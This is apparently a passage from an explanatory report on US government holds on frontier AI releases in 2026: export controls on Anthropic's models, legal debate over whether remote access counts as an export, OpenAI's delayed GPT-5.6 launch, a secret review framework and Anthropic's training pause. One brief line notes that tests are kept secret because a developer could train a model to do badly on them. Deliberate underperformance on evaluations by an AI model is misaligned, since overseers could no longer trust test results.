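Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to actively look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick said the department could reimpose restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

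Anthropic described its side of the agreement in more detail. It promised to:

- give officials early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards, so that they could test both before a broad release
- notify the government quickly of serious weaknesses and patterns of misuse
- provide staff and computing power for joint research
- work toward a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

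Early access was optional under the executive order, but for Anthropic it was now part of a deal that the Commerce Department could enforce by switching off the company's best models again.

Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable 5's return. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also stopped harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Blocked requests went to an older, weaker model. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users complained that the product had become worse, including for basic questions in biology. Mythos 5 returned only to approved American organizations at first, while Anthropic negotiated access for its other partners.

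The dispute also exposed the lack of any agreed standard for deciding when a weakness is bad enough to justify a shutdown. Anthropic argued that if every narrow weakness were sufficient, no developer could release a new model. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale that rates a weakness by:

1. how far it takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available
2. how many different kinds of attack it helps with
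3. how much work an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack
4. how easily people can find it

With such a scale, the June argument would have focused on the first point, since Anthropic's main defense was that other models could do the same. There would still be the question of who does the scoring, and a developer has an interest in a low score.

### Is remote use of a model an export?

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which its Bureau of Industry and Security can use to tell one company privately that it needs a license for certain exports, effective immediately. According to Just Security, the department had fairly regularly sent such letters to makers of computer chips and chipmaking equipment with customers in China. It had never before used export controls to cut off access to an AI model.

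Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second covers items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The law firm accepts that public evidence of the models' hacking abilities gave the government some reason to worry about foreign spies, but it found no precedent for using the second ground against all foreigners, whatever their purpose.

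A harder problem is that export law traditionally covers things that leave the country, and Fable 5 never did. It ran on its provider's servers, and users sent it questions over the internet. The government could try to treat three different things as the export:

| Possible export | Does a foreign user receive it? | Difficulty for the government |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | No | A control on them would affect only staff who handle them |
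| The model's answers | Yes | The letter named whole models, not dangerous kinds of answer |
| Access to the running model | Yes | The government had long treated remote use of software as outside export law |

Rozenshtein considers the weights the clearest fit, because they are the technology itself. He thinks some answers might also count, since the regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. The directive blocked answers that could arguably meet that definition, such as instructions for a cyberattack, along with answers that could not, such as a soup recipe.

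The case for treating access as an export is weaker. Mayer Brown cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives neither the technology nor the source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. The act would probably be unnecessary if the Commerce Department already had that power.

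Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But the rule applies only if the technology is "released." Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who types a question and reads the reply never sees the model's weights, design or source code, so nothing has been released.

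The government's best answer is probably to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a rival on the replies. Anthropic itself had accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough replies can reproduce much of a model's ability, giving someone access to the model is close to handing over the technology. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. With enough work, engineers can reconstruct a program's source code from the version that customers run, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes that version. The possibility of slow extraction has therefore not been enough to trigger the rule in the past.

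No court has decided whether the directive was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel it. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion also planned to seek an injunction. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented the company. Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding and negotiated. The Commerce Department can therefore use the same legal theory again, and the next developer will not know whether it is lawful.

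### GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the same day the Commerce Department eased its controls on Mythos 5. OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for about a month, and Sam Altman had discussed it at the White House in early June. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, the company thought it might have to stagger the release but did not expect a limit of around 20 companies, with the government approving each one.

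OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the company began the model's release with "a small group of trusted partners" at the government's request. OpenAI wrote that it had shared the partners' participation with officials, while Axios used the stronger word "approved". In a post announcing "Bad news", Altman explained that OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day.

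The administration consented on 8 July, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days later than planned. Altman's post makes this delay easier to measure than most. Outsiders have to guess when Baidu would otherwise have launched Ernie Bot, or Meta Threads. The GPT-5.6 delay is also the first known case in which the US government's examination of an unreleased model delayed its launch.

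OpenAI complied but wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from ordinary users, companies and people who defend computer networks. It accepted the limit as the quickest way to a full launch while officials worked out a repeatable procedure. Altman had proposed licensing in 2023, but this check had no basis in statute and no published test.

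The wait may have improved the product. Altman later said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after talks with the administration and called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*. He did not say what the changes were, and OpenAI has a reason to praise the government, whose goodwill it needs for its next launch.

### The delays and the pace of releases

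Nineteen days and 13 days are short by the standards of most regulation, but developers replace frontier models quickly. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over the government's review of models, says new models usually come out every few weeks or months.

| Interval between releases | Length | 19 days as a share | 13 days as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview to Fable 5, April to June 2026 | About 2 months | About a third | About a fifth |
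| OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5, April to August 2025 | Nearly 4 months | About a sixth | About a ninth |

A model gets the most attention while it is the newest, so losing a third of that time hurts its developer commercially. Rivals do not have to wait, and Meta and SpaceXAI both released updated models in the week that GPT-5.6 came out. Customers who had already built Fable into their work also had to switch to something else at a few hours' notice.

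However, neither restriction stopped a company from training its next model. A developer can keep working while a release is on hold, so the 13-day delay to GPT-5.6 did not necessarily delay GPT-6. The June restrictions changed when the public got access to two products, but there is no evidence that they slowed the development of more capable ones.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House did not publish it. An official told Axios on 3 August that the framework was not classified but that the administration would not "broadcast" it to everyone. The companies taking part have seen it, but the list of those companies is secret.

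Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many federal records. On 1 September it sued the Commerce Department, the Treasury and two White House offices for failing to respond and asked for a preliminary injunction. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) summarizes the case.

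The group asked for records on the procedure, the terms that companies had accepted, the government's legal authority, and the criteria for choosing trusted partners, but not for the classified tests. In its complaint, it argues that Congress cannot oversee the system and courts cannot review it while the rules stay hidden. It also argues that the request is urgent because new models would keep passing through the review while an ordinary records request was processed.

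Keeping the tests secret is reasonable, because a developer could otherwise train a model to do badly on them, and attackers might learn which abilities worry the NSA most. Neither reason applies to how long a review takes or how to appeal a decision.

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covered and whether it restricted developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The question about sharing had mattered in practice since September, when the White House made a short-lived request to keep new models from Britain's AISI. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

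### The White House Accord and the autumn launches

On 29 September AI companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, an executive order of the same day told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as their term for AI in general, not just for AI far beyond human ability.

The accord got its first deadlines on 3 December. Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The reported deadlines concern how the companies organize themselves and are not tied to the release of any model, though an auditor might find a problem that persuades a company to delay a release.

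Several major models came out between the summer and December, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4, Meta's Muse Wonder and Anthropic's Fable 5.2. The government is not known to have ordered any of them offline or publicly asked for a limited launch, but it may still have influenced their release. The September request about AISI implies that American officials were testing new models before release, and a developer that privately agreed on a date with them would not have needed to announce it. The public learned about the GPT-5.6 request only because OpenAI chose to disclose it. The autumn launches show that the June restrictions did not become a general freeze, but not whether officials cleared each model first.

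### Anthropic's own delay

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay than either of those in June. The company had postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay would last at least six weeks and that no particular incident prompted it. Anthropic wanted time to protect its model weights better and to improve alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend. It was moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects including alignment.

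Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

News reports differed on what else Anthropic had paused. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (2026) reports that the company postponed some product launches, while Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Models already on sale stayed available.

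Anthropic's six-week postponement of training was more than twice as long as Fable 5's absence and more than three times as long as GPT-5.6's wait. The comparison is loose because Anthropic had not announced a release date for the finished model and could make up some of the time by training faster or testing for a shorter period. However, starting training later can delay new abilities within the company as well as outside it, while a hold on release delays only outside access.

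The company also had its own reasons for the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that it faced growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies, and that its shares rose on the news. Investors evidently did not regard a six-week delay as a serious loss. This weakens the common argument that a leading developer would lose too much by slowing down alone, although one short delay is limited evidence.

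### Licensing or cooperation?

Critics with very different politics concluded that the events of June had in effect created a licensing system for frontier AI models. A day after the shutdown, Transformer argued in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* that developers now needed the government's permission to release a frontier model. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentator from a technology think tank called the executive order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". R Street said the Fable directive amounted to the preclearance that the order had disclaimed. The liberal Center for American Progress agreed in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, but conceded that the action against Anthropic's models might have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

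The administration can point out that its executive order makes testing voluntary and does not require developers to get a license. It can also describe the Fable directive as an emergency measure, taken under a different law after persuasion had failed. This is a fair reading of the law. No rule required OpenAI to get consent to release GPT-5.6, and the company could have launched it on 26 June without breaking the executive order.

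In practice OpenAI had much less freedom than that. Two weeks earlier the government had switched off a competitor's best model at a few hours' notice, and officials had complained that the competitor would not cooperate. OpenAI would have been reckless to assume that its own model was safe from the same treatment. It waited until officials agreed, as it would have under a licensing system.

The critics are right about the two June models. The Fable 5 directive was clearly a hold on release, because it kept a product from the public by legal order. The GPT-5.6 request was informal, like the Irish regulator's questions about Google's Bard, but it also counts as a hold because officials decided who could use the model and when everyone else could. It is much less certain that the government now approves every frontier release. The only known cases are these two, which occurred in the same month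 and involved models with strong hacking abilities, and the document that might settle the question is secret.

If this is licensing, it lacks the usual protections for applicants, who normally know the standard, have some idea how long the decision will take and can appeal. Even China's chatbot rule, whose official tests are also secret, gives companies a published list of documents and a national standard to practice on. The lack of rules matters more because officials also choose the trusted partners. The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration that could let one political party use a powerful new model before an election and keep it from the other.

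In an essay published days before the shutdown, Amodei had argued that government should be able to block a model that outside assessment showed to be unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favoritism. Anthropic accepted the power itself but complained that the June directive followed no transparent process grounded in technical facts.

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, proposes a procedure that would address much of this complaint. CAISI would have to make a written finding before the Commerce Department could restrict a model. In an emergency, congressional committees would receive the evidence within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless the government produced new evidence. The FRONTIER Act, still before Congress, similarly limits how long an order can last. A 30-day limit would not have brought Fable 5 back sooner, since the shutdown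 lasted 19 days. The written finding would have made more difference, because Anthropic could have contested the government's evidence in the first week instead of negotiating in private over evidence the public has still not seen.
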